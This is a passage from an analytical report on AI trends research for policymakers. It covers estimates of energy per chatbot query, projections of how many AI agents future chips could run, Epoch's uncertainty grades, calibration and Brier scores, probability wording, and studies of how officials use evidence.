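| Figure | Energy | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| De Vries, 2023 | 3 Wh | Estimate for a GPT-3.5 query with 4,000 input and 2,000 output tokens |
| Epoch AI, February 2025 | 0.3 Wh | Estimate for a GPT-4o query with a short input and 500 output tokens |
| Altman, June 2025 | 0.34 Wh | Average ChatGPT query, with no definition or method |
| Elsworth and colleagues, May 2025 data | 0.24 Wh | Median Gemini text prompt, including idle machines and cooling |
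| The same, narrower method | 0.10 Wh | AI chips only, in Google's most efficient data centers |
| Ostrovsky, July 2026 | 0.6 Wh | Estimate for a 100-word prompt to a free chatbot, including a share of the energy used to develop the model |

Altman's post doesn't make clear what counts as a query. Mytton, in *ChatGPT energy usage is 0.34 Wh per query*, asks whether it means one exchange or a whole conversation. The average may also be far from what a typical query uses. If one query in ten came with a 10,000-token document and used 2.5 Wh, while the rest used 0.08 Wh, the average would be 0.32 Wh, four times what nine queries in ten used.

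Google's 0.24 Wh per prompt is the sum of 0.14 for the AI chips, 0.06 for the other processors and memory in the servers, 0.02 for idle machines and 0.02 for cooling and other overhead. The figure excludes training, users' own devices and the network outside the data center. Elsworth and colleagues chose the median because a small share of prompts uses a disproportionate amount of energy. They calculated the average energy per prompt for each Gemini model, ranked the models by that average, and reported the average for the model that served the middle prompt. The resulting figure is reasonable for describing a typical user, but not for calculating total energy use.

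They also report that the median fell 33-fold in a year, which implies it was about 8 Wh in May 2024, well above the 3 Wh that critics of AI's energy use were quoting. They attribute a factor of 23 to better models and 1.4 to busier machines. Because the median depends on which model serves the middle prompt, moving most users to a smaller model could lower it suddenly and sharply.

Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) says Altman's figure corroborates the estimate and notes that Google's is similar. The disclosures make 3 Wh look far too high for ordinary chat in 2025. They are weaker support for 0.3 Wh itself, because Epoch's estimate was deliberately high, Altman did not define his figure, and Google's figure is for another company's models.

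In early 2025, ChatGPT had 300 million users sending a billion messages a day. At 0.3 Wh per message, that would require 12.5 MW. By June 2026 it had about a billion weekly users. If energy per message and messages per user stayed the same, they would require about 42 MW, less than half a percent of the tens of gigawatts that Ostrovsky says AI computing now uses worldwide. An official planning for electricity demand would therefore learn little from the energy used by a chat message.

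Much of the text that models process now comes from agents rather than chats. Downing (2026), in *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*, reports that on OpenRouter, which gives access to many companies' models, agents used 7.3 trillion tokens and humans 1.4 trillion. Agents mostly reread text they have already processed, which takes less computation, so five times the tokens doesn't mean five times the energy. According to vLLM (2026), an open-source project for running models, OpenAI reported that its coding agent Codex produced 64% of the combined Codex and ChatGPT output for business customers as of June 2026.

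### How many agents the chips could run

Epoch's estimate of the future agent population has no disclosure to check it against yet. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, summarize the calculation, which has two main factors:

concurrent agents = number of chips × agents per chip

The first factor comes from projected shipments, from 2025 through 2027, of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. Memory is a sensible starting point because it limits how many chips companies can make. Epoch AI found that the four largest chip designers used over 90% of the world's supply by value in 2025. Li and Bye convert the memory into an equivalent number of Nvidia GB300 chips, then multiply by how many agents each can run at once.

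The estimate is about 30 to 170 million agents for the most capable models and 1.9 billion for DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper one. The number of chips is the same for every model, so the choice of model alone changes the result by a factor of up to 63, or about 7.9x either side of the geometric mean. If the chip count were uncertain by 2x, the combined uncertainty would be 8.9x, and knowing the exact number of chips would only reduce it to 7.9x.

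People will run a mixture of models, so the choice of model isn't an unknown constant like utilization. If a tenth of the chips ran DeepSeek V4 Pro and the rest ran frontier models at the middle of their range, there would be about 250 million agents, three quarters of them on DeepSeek. If half the chips ran DeepSeek, there would be nearly a billion agents, almost all of them on DeepSeek. Combining the models into one wide range would hide how the total depends on the mix, so a separate estimate for each model is better.

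The number of agents per chip is also changing quickly. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that total computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold over the same period. Each unit of computing capacity could therefore support about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier.

### Common failures

Leaving out a factor can distort an estimate more than misjudging one, because the error range won't account for the omission. The agent estimate describes what the chips could support, but leaves out demand, unfinished data centers and chips used for training. Demand is the hardest of these to add. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* notes that demand depends on capabilities and adoption, which are difficult to forecast, while supply is much more concrete.

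Li and Bye also use revenue to test demand. If only 20% of the computing capacity served paying customers at current prices, it would bring in $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year. Leading AI companies' revenue would reach about $1 trillion by the end of 2027 if it kept growing fivefold a year. At current prices, that would pay for only 4% to 8% of the total capacity. But prices may fall. Stewart reports that the cost of a given level of AI performance has been falling about 47% a quarter, so the same money could soon pay for many more agents.

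An ambiguous unit can change the answer just as much. Li and Bye define an agent as one continuously running session of a model, which doesn't specify its speed. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI systems, counts how many DeepSeek V4 Pro agents a system can run at 20, 60 or 180 tokens per second. Each counts as one agent, even though the fastest writes nine times as much as the slowest in the same time.

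Converting agents into workers adds another problem. A week has 168 hours and a full-time job takes about 40, so 1.9 billion agents running nonstop would work as many hours as 8 billion employees. This conversion doesn't account for how fast or how well the agents work. Epoch AI's earlier *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* also tried defining a worker by the computation a human brain might need, which gave around 100,000 workers, far below its main estimate.

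The largest figure is the most likely to spread. Li and Bye present Stewart's upper bound of nearly two billion agents as the result under their central assumption about hardware. An even cheaper model or more efficient software could exceed that bound, and it is not a forecast. A minister could safely say that chips shipped through 2027 could run 30 to 170 million agents on the most capable models of 2026, if companies finish the data centers and customers want the work. A headline announcing two billion AI workers by 2027 would leave out both conditions and the assumption of a cheap model, and would treat an agent as equal to a worker.

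## Stating uncertainty and how officials read it

Once researchers have worked out how far off an estimate could be, they have to explain this to the people who will act on it. Readers can misunderstand both the numbers that AI trends researchers mostly use, such as a 90% interval, and the words that governments have more often used, such as "likely".

### Epoch's confidence grades

Epoch AI gives each model in its database one of three grades, each of which stands for a 90% interval. For a model with a recorded training compute of 10²⁶ FLOP, the grades mean:

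| Grade | Margin | 90% interval (FLOP) | Half of estimates should be within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3x | 3.3×10²⁵ to 3×10²⁶ | 1.6x |
| Likely | 10x | 10²⁵ to 10²⁷ | 2.6x |
| Speculative | 31x | 3.2×10²⁴ to 3.1×10²⁷ | 4.1x |

The last column assumes that errors follow a bell curve on a log scale. If so, even a Speculative estimate has a 50% chance of being within about a factor of four of the true value.

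Epoch labels a training compute estimate Confident if the developer reported the details, or left out only the utilization, which for language models is typically between 30% and 50%. MedBERT, a medical language model, was trained for a week on one V100 chip. Its estimate is Likely because the developers didn't report the number format, which could change the compute by a factor of four. The estimate for GPT-4 is Speculative because Epoch had to rely on secondhand reports about the chips and training time.

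The grade also covers a model's parameter count and training data size, and it describes the least certain recorded figure. A model whose training compute is known precisely can therefore be graded Speculative because Epoch had to guess the amount of data. An official who looks up only the compute might distrust a reliable number.

Researchers can check these grades when companies disclose more. About one in ten Confident estimates should be wrong by more than 3x. Nesov revised the compute estimate for Claude Opus from 3×10²⁶ to 7×10²⁵ FLOP, a change of about 4.3x. That would be outside the margin for a Confident estimate but well within the margin for a Likely one.

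### A probability that one model is better

In November, Álvarez and Barry changed the method behind Epoch's capabilities index (*Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, 2026). Epoch can now give the probability that one model is more capable than another, and its intervals for individual models have a sounder basis.

The old method was frequentist. A 90% confidence interval comes from a procedure that would capture the true value in 90% of repeated samples. Many readers think there is a 90% chance that the reported interval contains the true value, which isn't strictly correct. A Bayesian 90% credible interval can be read that way if the statistical model's assumptions hold.

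Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula behind the index:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α controls how quickly scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Software generates about 4,000 sets of values for C, D and α that are plausible given the published scores. A model's index score is its average capability across the sets, and its 90% interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile. The 72% chance that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 means Astra had the higher capability in roughly 2,880 of the 4,000 sets.

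Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart report that the new method changed the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by about one point on average. Leading models have recently gained about 14 points a year, so one point is less than a month of progress.

An older data file from Epoch AI listed Gemini 3 Pro at 153.99, with an interval from 151.54 to 158.38. The interval is nearly seven points wide, or about six months of progress, so the decimals are meaningless. An adviser should write "about 154, probably between 152 and 158".

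The intervals on the new index are also relative. Epoch fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so these two models have no interval, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to them.

Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, also criticizes how Epoch treats perfect scores. The new method can't handle a score of exactly 100%, so Epoch clips it to 99.9%. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.21, an expected score of 99.9% puts a model 33 points above the benchmark's difficulty, while 99.99% puts it 44 points above. A perfect score only shows that the test was too easy, so the difference between 33 and 44 comes entirely from where Epoch clips. The effect on the index is much smaller than 11 points, because the method allows for noise and each model must have at least four scores between 10% and 90%. But the interval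 doesn't include uncertainty about where to clip.

### Calibration and the Brier score

The reliability of an interval or a probability depends on the skill of the person stating it, and people can practice that skill. In RAND's *Forecasting Like a Pro* (2024), Lennart Heim, the compute researcher who wrote about DeepSeek for RAND, describes attending a calibration workshop where participants answered questions such as how many cows there are on the planet. Trivia works well for this because the organizer can look up the answer and tell participants at once whether their ranges contained it.

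Heim then joined a public forecasting platform and met with a group every two weeks to forecast. When reading the news, Heim notes developments to watch for and sometimes changes a forecast right away. This habit is also useful to advisers, who can list in a briefing the events that should change its conclusion.

Measuring calibration takes many answers. Someone whose 90% intervals contain the truth only 80% of the time will miss four out of twenty on average, but has a 41% chance of missing three or fewer, which could pass for good calibration. A single workshop can therefore expose severe overconfidence but will often miss mild overconfidence.

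For yes-or-no events, forecasters often use the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (p − o)²

Here p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. Suppose two analysts forecast the same five events:

| Event | Cautious analyst | Bold analyst | Happened? | Cautious penalty | Bold penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 95% | Yes | 0.01 | 0.0025 |
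| B | 80% | 95% | Yes | 0.04 | 0.0025 |
| C | 70% | 95% | No | 0.49 | 0.9025 |
| D | 60% | 95% | Yes | 0.16 | 0.0025 |
| E | 20% | 5% | No | 0.04 | 0.0025 |
| Average | | | | 0.148 | 0.183 |

Both analysts rated the actual outcome as more likely than not for four of the five events. The bolder analyst scored better than the other on all four, but lost more on event C than they gained on those four combined.

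An analyst who said 60% every time would have been perfectly calibrated, since three of the five events happened, but would have scored 0.24, barely better than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. The Brier score therefore measures both calibration and how well an analyst tells likely events from unlikely ones.

The Brier score also rewards honesty. If an event has probability p and the forecaster says q, the expected penalty is (q − p)² higher than if the forecaster had said p. Someone who believes 70% but says 90% to sound decisive should expect an extra penalty of 0.04.

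### Words for probabilities

Government analysts have long preferred words to numbers for stating uncertainty, and Sherman Kent of the CIA described the problem with this in a 1964 essay, "Words of Estimative Probability". In 1951 Kent's office had warned of a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia. A State Department official asked what odds that meant. Kent had meant 65 to 35 in favor of an attack, and the official had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

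Kent proposed tying each phrase to a range of probabilities, and several institutions now do this. The table compares the scales used by US intelligence agencies, their British counterparts and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments.

| US intelligence | UK intelligence | IPCC |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain, 95–99% | Almost certain, 95% or more | Virtually certain, 99–100% |
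| Very likely, 80–95% | Highly likely, 80–90% | Very likely, 90–100% |
| Likely, 55–80% | Likely, 55–75% | Likely, 66–100% |
| Roughly even chance, 45–55% | Realistic possibility, 40–50% | About as likely as not, 33–66% |
| Unlikely, 20–45% | Unlikely, 25–35% | Unlikely, 0–33% |
| Very unlikely, 5–20% | Highly unlikely, 10–20% | Very unlikely, 0–10% |
| Almost no chance, 1–5% | Remote chance, up to 5% | Exceptionally unlikely, 0–1% |

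American intelligence analysts call a 15% risk "very unlikely," while climate scientists call it "unlikely." The British intelligence scale leaves gaps between its ranges, so it has no term for a 92% chance.

Epoch's grades can cause a similar confusion. An official used to any of these scales might read "Likely" beside a compute figure to mean that the figure is probably right. Epoch means there is a 90% chance that the true value is within a factor of ten of the figure. A researcher writing for government should therefore give the range instead of the grade.

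Both the IPCC and the US agencies also separate likelihood from confidence, which depends on how good the evidence is. The US rules bar analysts from putting the two in the same sentence. Anyone can say with high confidence that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, but an analyst may give a 50% chance that a rival government will pass a law simply because there is little evidence either way.

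The International AI Safety Report 2026, which international experts wrote for governments, mostly uses looser language. It describes three paths for AI progress through 2030 as plausible: slowing down, continuing at the current pace and accelerating dramatically. This wording honestly reflects how little anyone knows, but a reader could take "plausible" to mean almost anything from 5% to 60%, much like Kent's "serious possibility".

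Forecasters also lose information when they use vague words. Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues measured this loss in a 2018 study of 888,328 forecasts from a geopolitical forecasting tournament. They rounded each numerical probability to the middle of a broad category, like those on the intelligence scales, and scored the forecasts again. Accuracy fell consistently, and not only for extreme probabilities or short-term questions. The forecasters could evidently tell 60% from 75%, though an official might call both "likely". But the study measured accuracy, and decision-makers may not use the extra precision.

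### Experiments with officials

The most relevant experiment on how officials read confidence intervals comes from development aid. In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, Vivalt and Coville (2023) surveyed people at World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops, including government officials, aid agency staff and researchers. Participants estimated how likely each possible effect of a program was, such as one to improve school attendance, and did so again after seeing evidence on the program. Vivalt and Coville randomly varied the results shown and the width of the confidence intervals.

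They compared the answers with those of an ideal Bayesian, who moves toward the new result by:

share of the gap closed = prior variance / (prior variance + study variance)

Suppose an official expects a program to raise attendance by 3 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 2, and a study then finds an increase of 5 points. If the study's estimate has a standard deviation of 1, the official should move 80% of the way to it and expect 4.6 points. If the standard deviation is 4, the official should move only 20% of the way and expect 3.4.

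Participants distinguished too little between precise and imprecise results, which Vivalt and Coville call variance neglect. They also changed their beliefs more in response to good news than to bad. Together, the two biases could lead them to expect an effect almost 10% larger than a Bayesian with the same starting beliefs would. Their 95% intervals would be 31% narrower than the Bayesian's.

The officials started with higher expectations than the researchers and were more certain of them, although they knew less about the programs. But the two groups didn't differ significantly in how they handled new evidence, so a trends researcher who moves into government may neglect the error bars too.

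Participants paid more attention to precision when they saw a study's sample size instead of the equivalent confidence interval. Showing the range of the middle half of results along with the confidence interval also made people respond more to the evidence. Trends researchers could similarly write "this growth rate comes from 60 models" or "this one comes from two", though nobody seems to have tested that with AI figures. Giving a count wouldn't work for a single compute estimate, because its uncertainty comes from guesses about the inputs.

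Only 162 of the 526 eligible workshop attendees completed the survey, mainly because interviewers could reach them only during breaks. The attendees had also chosen to spend a week on program evaluation, so other officials may well neglect precision more than they did. Most of the policymakers were program officers and mid-level staff, the kind of people who brief ministers.

In separate experiments that Friedman published with Jennifer Lerner and Richard Zeckhauser in 2017, national security professionals who received numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions, and more open to gathering further information, than those who received probabilities in words. This counts against the common worry that numbers make decision-makers reckless. But when participants had to estimate the probabilities themselves, using numbers made them more overconfident, especially those who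 were least accurate. It therefore seems safer for an adviser to give an official a calibrated probability than to ask the official to estimate one.

### Experiments with the public

There is more research on the public, but it's less clear how well the results apply to officials. In a 2009 study, David Budescu and colleagues gave 223 volunteers sentences from an IPCC report and asked what probabilities terms such as "very likely" conveyed. Readers interpreted the terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. They took "very likely", which the IPCC defines as above 90%, to mean well below that, and many did so even with the definitions available. Printing the numerical range beside the term in each sentence helped. A later study in 24 countries and 17 languages found much the same pattern. The easiest way to apply this in a briefing is to write "very likely (90–100%)" every time rather than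 rely on a table at the front.

Many advisers worry that admitting uncertainty will make people stop listening. In *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, Gaertig and Simmons (2018) ran 11 studies in which 4,806 participants received advice about an uncertain event, then rated it or chose between advisers. Participants rated advisers who said they were "not sure" lower than confident ones. But they didn't rate advisers lower for giving a range or a probability, or for saying that one outcome was more likely than another. The one exception, according to Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*, was that people disliked it when advisers who seemed confident added "probably".

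People may rate advice highly without following it. *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice...* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2023) tested whether people follow advice in 12 studies with 17,615 participants. In most of them, American sports fans predicted a number, such as the total points in a football game, and then saw a forecast from a statistical model or a human adviser. They usually then chose whether to submit their own number or the forecast. Accurate predictions earned a bonus.

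Half the participants might read only that the model's best prediction was 45 points. The other half also read that there was a 75% chance of a total between 30 and 60. In 11 of the 12 studies, people who saw the interval followed the advice more often, though not all of the differences were statistically significant. The result held for wide and narrow intervals and for forecasts of COVID-19 deaths.

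Gaertig and Simmons suggest two explanations. People may not believe an adviser who claims to know the exact outcome, and an interval lets them check their own guess. Someone who had predicted 70 points, for example, would see that 70 was outside the likely range. This check could be useful with a minister who already has a number in mind.

In 2020, Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues published five experiments on trust in published facts, such as unemployment figures, rather than in forecasts. The experiments involved 5,780 people, and one ran on the BBC News website. Numerical ranges reduced trust in the figures only slightly, while vague statements that a figure could be somewhat higher or lower reduced it more. Together with the results on "not sure", this suggests that advisers lose more credibility by being vague than by being uncertain.

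These experiments show that ranges don't inherently put people off, but they can't show how ranges fare in politics, because none of the participants had to defend a decision in public or negotiate with a finance ministry. A sports fan who picks a wrong range loses at most a few dollars, while a minister who quotes a range may hear the opposition repeat the unfavorable end of it.

### One number or a range

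The economist Charles Manski has long criticized governments for "incredible certitude", meaning exact predictions that the evidence can't support. *Unimaginative Uncertainty* (Recht, 2026) discusses one of his main targets, the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates what proposed laws would cost the US government. Manski wants the office to publish a low and a high estimate, with a 10% chance that the cost falls below the low estimate and a 10% chance that it exceeds the high one. Another option is a fan chart like the Bank of England's, in which the range of forecasts for economic growth widens with time.

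Officials understandably want one number, because a budget has to add up and a law needs a figure that courts can apply. In an often repeated and perhaps apocryphal story, President Lyndon Johnson told an economist who offered a range of forecasts, "Ranges are for cattle. Give me a number." The format that Gaertig and Simmons tested meets much of this demand by giving a best guess first and then an interval. An official who needs one number can use the best guess, and the adviser has still disclosed the uncertainty.

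Recht, who teaches a course on forecasting, doubts that uncertainty intervals help much. People can use a chance of rain to decide whether to take an umbrella, but it's unclear what a finance minister should do differently if growth will probably be between 0% and 7%. Recht thinks people want to know what to do if the forecast is wrong. This is a fair criticism of many briefings, including those on AI. If every value in a compute estimate's interval leads to the same decision, the interval adds little. If a legal threshold falls inside the interval, the adviser needs a plan for values on either side of it.

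Recht also points out that an interval depends on modeling choices but doesn't include the uncertainty in those choices. In Epoch's comparison of Chinese and other models, for example, the gap in training compute widened by 1.7x a year under one reasonable rule for fitting the trend and 1.2x under another. A minister who saw an interval calculated under one rule wouldn't learn from it that the other exists. Reporting both results would take one more sentence and be more informative.

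### Probabilities of catastrophe

The sharpest dispute concerns a different kind of number, the probability that advanced AI will cause human extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments shouldn't use these figures. A government that restricts people's freedom has to be able to justify it, and they think there are only three ways to justify a probability:

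- **Past cases.** Insurers estimate the risk of a car accident from the records of similar drivers, but no past event is much like extinction caused by AI.
- **A reliable theory.** Scientists can estimate the risk of a catastrophic asteroid because they understand the physics and have observed thousands of small impacts. AI risk depends on future technology and politics, for which there is no such theory.
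- **A forecaster's judgment.** This relies on the forecaster's track record, which may not carry over to such an unusual event.

In a months-long tournament in 2022, the median estimate of the risk that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among forecasters with excellent records. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, and a quarter of the forecasters gave figures too close to zero to see on a chart. The participants tried to persuade each other, but few changed their minds.

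A good Brier score can't settle who is right, because Brier scoring hardly penalizes exaggerating a tiny risk. Someone who puts a one-in-a-million risk at 1% has overstated it ten-thousandfold, but the expected penalty is only 0.0001. Saying 60% for an event with a 70% chance carries an expected penalty of 0.01, a hundred times as much. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take about a trillion forecasts to reliably distinguish a perfect forecaster from one who is equally good except that they never give a probability below 1%.

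They also doubt that officials can use the numbers. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, once put the probability of AI doom at 15% and presented this as optimistic. They think experts express vague fears as precise numbers, which policymakers then interpret as vague fears again.

One reply is that if nobody can justify an estimate of 5%, then treating the risk as negligible is also unjustified. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves make a forecast without a reference class when they write that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. They answer that the burden of proof falls on those who want to limit other people's freedom, which is a reasonable political principle but doesn't reduce the risk.

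Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, object to demanding strong evidence before governments act, because some harms are hard to measure and companies can choose which evidence to release. They add that a good record can mislead, as with the space shuttle Challenger, which had nine successful launches before it exploded. A shuttle with a one-in-ten chance of disaster on each launch would complete nine in a row 39% of the time. Casper and colleagues conclude that early regulation should aim to produce evidence, for instance by making companies more transparent. A government doesn't need a precise probability of disaster to justify collecting information, but their argument is much weaker support for costly restrictions.

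Narayanan and Kapoor's argument barely affects estimates of training compute. A model's developer already knows how much compute it used, and disclosure can show whether an outsider's interval was right. Researchers also have many comparable cases and an arithmetic formula, both of which forecasts of extinction lack. Manski's criticism does apply to compute estimates when someone quotes a figure without its range, and Recht's applies when the range doesn't account for a choice that could change the answer.

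Projections of trends are less certain than measurements, but anyone can check them against the outcome within a few years. Narayanan and Kapoor accept such forecasts, including those of benchmark scores and economic effects, as long as the outcome is well defined. They point to a question about whether machines would match human intelligence by 2040, to which forecasters gave a 96% chance. The question's resolution criteria defined the match by exam results, so the forecast means little for policy.

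The objection also applies when researchers use compute figures to predict how dangerous AI will be. Some forecasts of human-level AI assume that it will need about as much computation as a human brain, and extend the compute trend until it reaches that amount. The trend may be well measured, but Narayanan and Kapoor consider the assumption about the brain far shakier than anything in asteroid research. A narrow interval on the trend line can make the forecast date look well supported when most of the uncertainty is in that assumption.

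## Which analytical habits policymakers value

Stating an estimate well helps an adviser only if officials want estimates. Nobody seems to have surveyed AI policy staff about this, so the best evidence comes from research on other officials, such as mayors and national security staff. Weaker evidence comes from people who work in AI policy, who have described what officials respond to, and from job advertisements, which show what governments look for in advisers.

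### An experiment with Brazilian mayors

In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) checked what local governments did after their mayors heard about some research, whereas most studies rely on officials' own accounts of what they value. They worked with Brazil's National Confederation of Municipalities. From the 1,818 mayors due to attend its convention, they randomly chose 881 to invite to a 45-minute session on reminder letters to taxpayers, which had increased tax payments in earlier studies.

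Between 15 and 24 months later, they asked local officials whether their municipality was sending such letters. In the group without invitations, 32% of municipalities were. Attending the session raised the probability by 10 percentage points. Only 38% of the invited mayors attended, so the average effect of an invitation was about 4 points.

That is a large effect for one short session, but the letters were cheap and mayors had the power to send them. A minister who hears that training compute is growing 5x a year has no equally easy way to respond. Hjort and colleagues also acknowledge that some mayors may simply have learned that the letters existed, and that a recommendation without evidence might have worked as well.

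A second experiment tested which kinds of studies officials want. The 764 participants, mostly mayors, received lottery tickets for a trip to the United States and could give some up to learn the result of a study on early childhood programs. They gave up tickets worth about $36 on average, and more if the study had a large sample. Of those who said they preferred large studies, 59% gave statistical precision as a reason.

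Participants also changed their beliefs more after seeing a large study, though probably less than an ideal Bayesian would have. About a quarter didn't change their beliefs at all. So officials care about the quality of evidence, but an adviser can't count on quality alone to persuade them.

### Surveys of American officials

In 2011, Avey and Desch (2014) asked current and former US national security officials which kinds of social science they found useful. Of the 915 people they contacted, 234 completed the survey. In late 2017 and early 2018, the Teaching, Research and International Policy project (TRIP, 2018) at the College of William & Mary asked 625 officials similar questions. The table shows the share who called each method "very useful". Area studies means research on a particular region, and formal models are mathematical descriptions of how governments or people behave.

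| Method | 2011 | 2017–18 |
|---|---|---|
| Area studies | 66% | 48% |
| Contemporary case studies | 60% | 53% |
| Historical case studies | 54% | 40% |
| Policy analysis | 53% | 64% |
| Quantitative analysis | 18% | 36% |
| Theoretical analysis | 5% | 7% |
| Formal models | 4% | 10% |

The rating for quantitative analysis doubled, but this doesn't show that officials changed their minds, because the later survey also covered trade and development officials. *Does Social Science Inform Foreign Policy?* (Avey, Desch and colleagues, 2022) reports important differences between them and the national security officials.

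The low scores in 2011 are less bad for trends researchers than they look. Another 53% of officials called quantitative analysis "somewhat useful", and 64% called economics very useful. Avey and Desch conclude that officials object to technique for its own sake, and that economic analysis and opinion polls are the main exceptions to their dislike of quantitative work. Counting chips or measuring growth is more like economic analysis and polling than like a formal model of how states behave.

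The officials' written comments, published in Avey and Desch's *2011 Policymaker Survey* (2013), fit this reading. One official cited analysis of economic and demographic trends as an example of useful research. Another complained of work more concerned with "the elegance of the model than the policy utility", and a third dismissed any paper longer than 10 to 15 pages.

TRIP also asked officials what kept their colleagues from using academic work. Lack of time was cited as a very significant obstacle by 56%, work that was too abstract by 45%, and work that wasn't timely by 35%. Only 11% cited work that was too quantitative. A trends researcher moving into policy should probably worry less about using numbers than about taking too long to reach the point.

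Officials rarely apply research directly. In 2011, 12% said that social science evidence applied directly to their work, while 71% said it gave them intellectual background. A trend estimate's influence is therefore hard to detect, since the estimate may change how an official thinks about AI without appearing in a decision.

These surveys are also limited by who answered them. According to Good Authority's *Measuring what policymakers want from academics*, most of the 2011 respondents were fairly senior and came from the Defense Department, although junior staff across government often use research. The average respondent was 59, and a 30-year-old official who drafts AI briefings might answer quite differently.

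### What 145 studies agree on

Oliver, Innvar and colleagues (2014) covered a much wider range of officials in *A systematic review of barriers to and facilitators of the use of evidence*. They collected 145 studies, most of them about health, from more than 59 countries and counted how many mentioned each factor that helped or hindered the use of evidence.

| Factor | Studies calling it a barrier | Studies calling it a help |
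|---|---|---|
| Access to research | 63 | 65 |
| Clarity, relevance and reliability | 54 | 46 |
| Timing or opportunity | 42 | 24 |
| Policymakers' research skills | 26 | 22 |
| Collaboration | 8 | 49 |
| Relationships with policymakers | 8 | 39 |

Publishing data for free, as Epoch does, addresses the most common barrier, and clear, reliable estimates help with the second most common. But collaboration and relationships also rank high, and researchers don't build those by improving their data analysis.

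The counts can't show which factor matters most. Oliver and colleagues gave every study equal weight and didn't assess study quality. The results included people's perceptions in 109 of the studies, but observations in only 11. Researchers often outnumbered officials among the people interviewed, so some of the agreement may reflect what researchers believe about officials. The review supports a general preference for clear, timely and accessible work, but it offers little guidance on specific choices such as whether to include a 90% interval.

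### What people in AI policy report

Evidence about AI policy itself comes mostly from people with a stake in the answer. *Technical governance*, a 2026 guide from the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, says that nearly any technical job in AI governance requires at least comfort with numbers and data, and that the ability to explain technical ideas to non-experts often matters more than being at the research frontier. In policy jobs, political and bureaucratic skills matter just as much. 80,000 Hours spoke to several experts, but it exists to steer people toward careers like these, so it has a reason to emphasize demand.

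For its impact report on 2025, Epoch AI (2026) asked people who use its work how it had helped them and published ten of the replies. Abi Olvera, research director at the Golden Gate Institute for AI, wrote that Epoch was "highly trusted by all camps" and that people in Washington didn't see its reasoning as motivated. Epoch chose which replies to print, and none came from a serving official. They came from people at think tanks, research groups, a university, a funder and Google DeepMind.

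The replies are more informative about how such people use trends research. Respondents took parameter values from Epoch's reports for their own forecasts, cited its figures and used its database to compare countries' computing power. Philip Fox of the KIRA Center wrote that a report based on that database had informed conversations with senior policymakers in Germany. Officials may therefore receive many of Epoch's estimates through intermediaries, who decide what to leave out.

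Governments show what they value more reliably by what they pay for than by what they praise. Epoch did 13 commissioned projects and consultations in 2025, and its paying clients included the UK AI Security Institute and the EU AI Office, which enforces parts of the EU's AI Act. Both have their own technical staff, so they evidently thought an outside estimate was worth buying.

Lennart Heim, a compute researcher, said in an interview with RAND about forecasting that an exponential trend is the signal to alert policymakers. In *Day 2 Opening Remarks* (Heim, 2025), he told a Washington audience that the work began this way, with a chart of training compute that doubled every six months.

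Advisers who describe a trend as exponential should also give its doubling time. An economy that grows 5% a year is growing exponentially, but it takes 14 years to double. Officials should worry about growth that is fast compared with how quickly the government can act. If a law takes two years to pass and the compute used in the largest training runs doubles every six months, those runs will use 16 times as much compute by the time the law passes.

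In the same talk, Heim cited the misreading of DeepSeek's success as an example of why officials need technical help. Heim thought the model was fairly predictable and blamed the reaction on a shortage of "adults in the room" who understood the technology.

Kevin Wei, a fellow at RAND who works on tests of AI capabilities, told researchers in *Policy-Oriented AI Evaluations* (2025) that policymakers might have only a minute for a one-page summary. A bare test score means little to them, so Wei recommended connecting it to a specific risk, a threshold for concern and something the government could do.

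Wei also advised researchers to choose what to measure partly by whether the result would prompt officials to act, even if the capability wasn't the most worrying one on its own. This is sensible advice for getting attention, but it should make trends researchers uneasy, because publishing results selected for their effect on officials will give a distorted picture of AI even when every number is correct.

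*What Evidence Week Taught Us About Engaging with Parliament* (Wymes, 2026) gives the most detailed account of meeting politicians. A team from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative spent months preparing to brief British parliamentarians on access to advanced AI, with a script that took under five minutes. Few conversations followed it. Some visitors knew AI infrastructure in detail, others were new to the subject, and their questions ranged from national security to skills. Wymes concluded that agility matters as much as expertise.

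Wymes manages programs at the Initiative, and the visitors had chosen to attend an event about research, so the account may make politicians seem more curious than they usually are. The speakers in this field also have ties to each other. Heim commented on drafts of the 80,000 Hours guide and helped build a supercomputer database that Epoch published. A managing director at Coefficient Giving, the main funder of 80,000 Hours, supplied a testimonial for Epoch. Their agreement that technical translators are scarce is therefore weaker evidence than the same agreement among strangers would be.

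### What employers ask for

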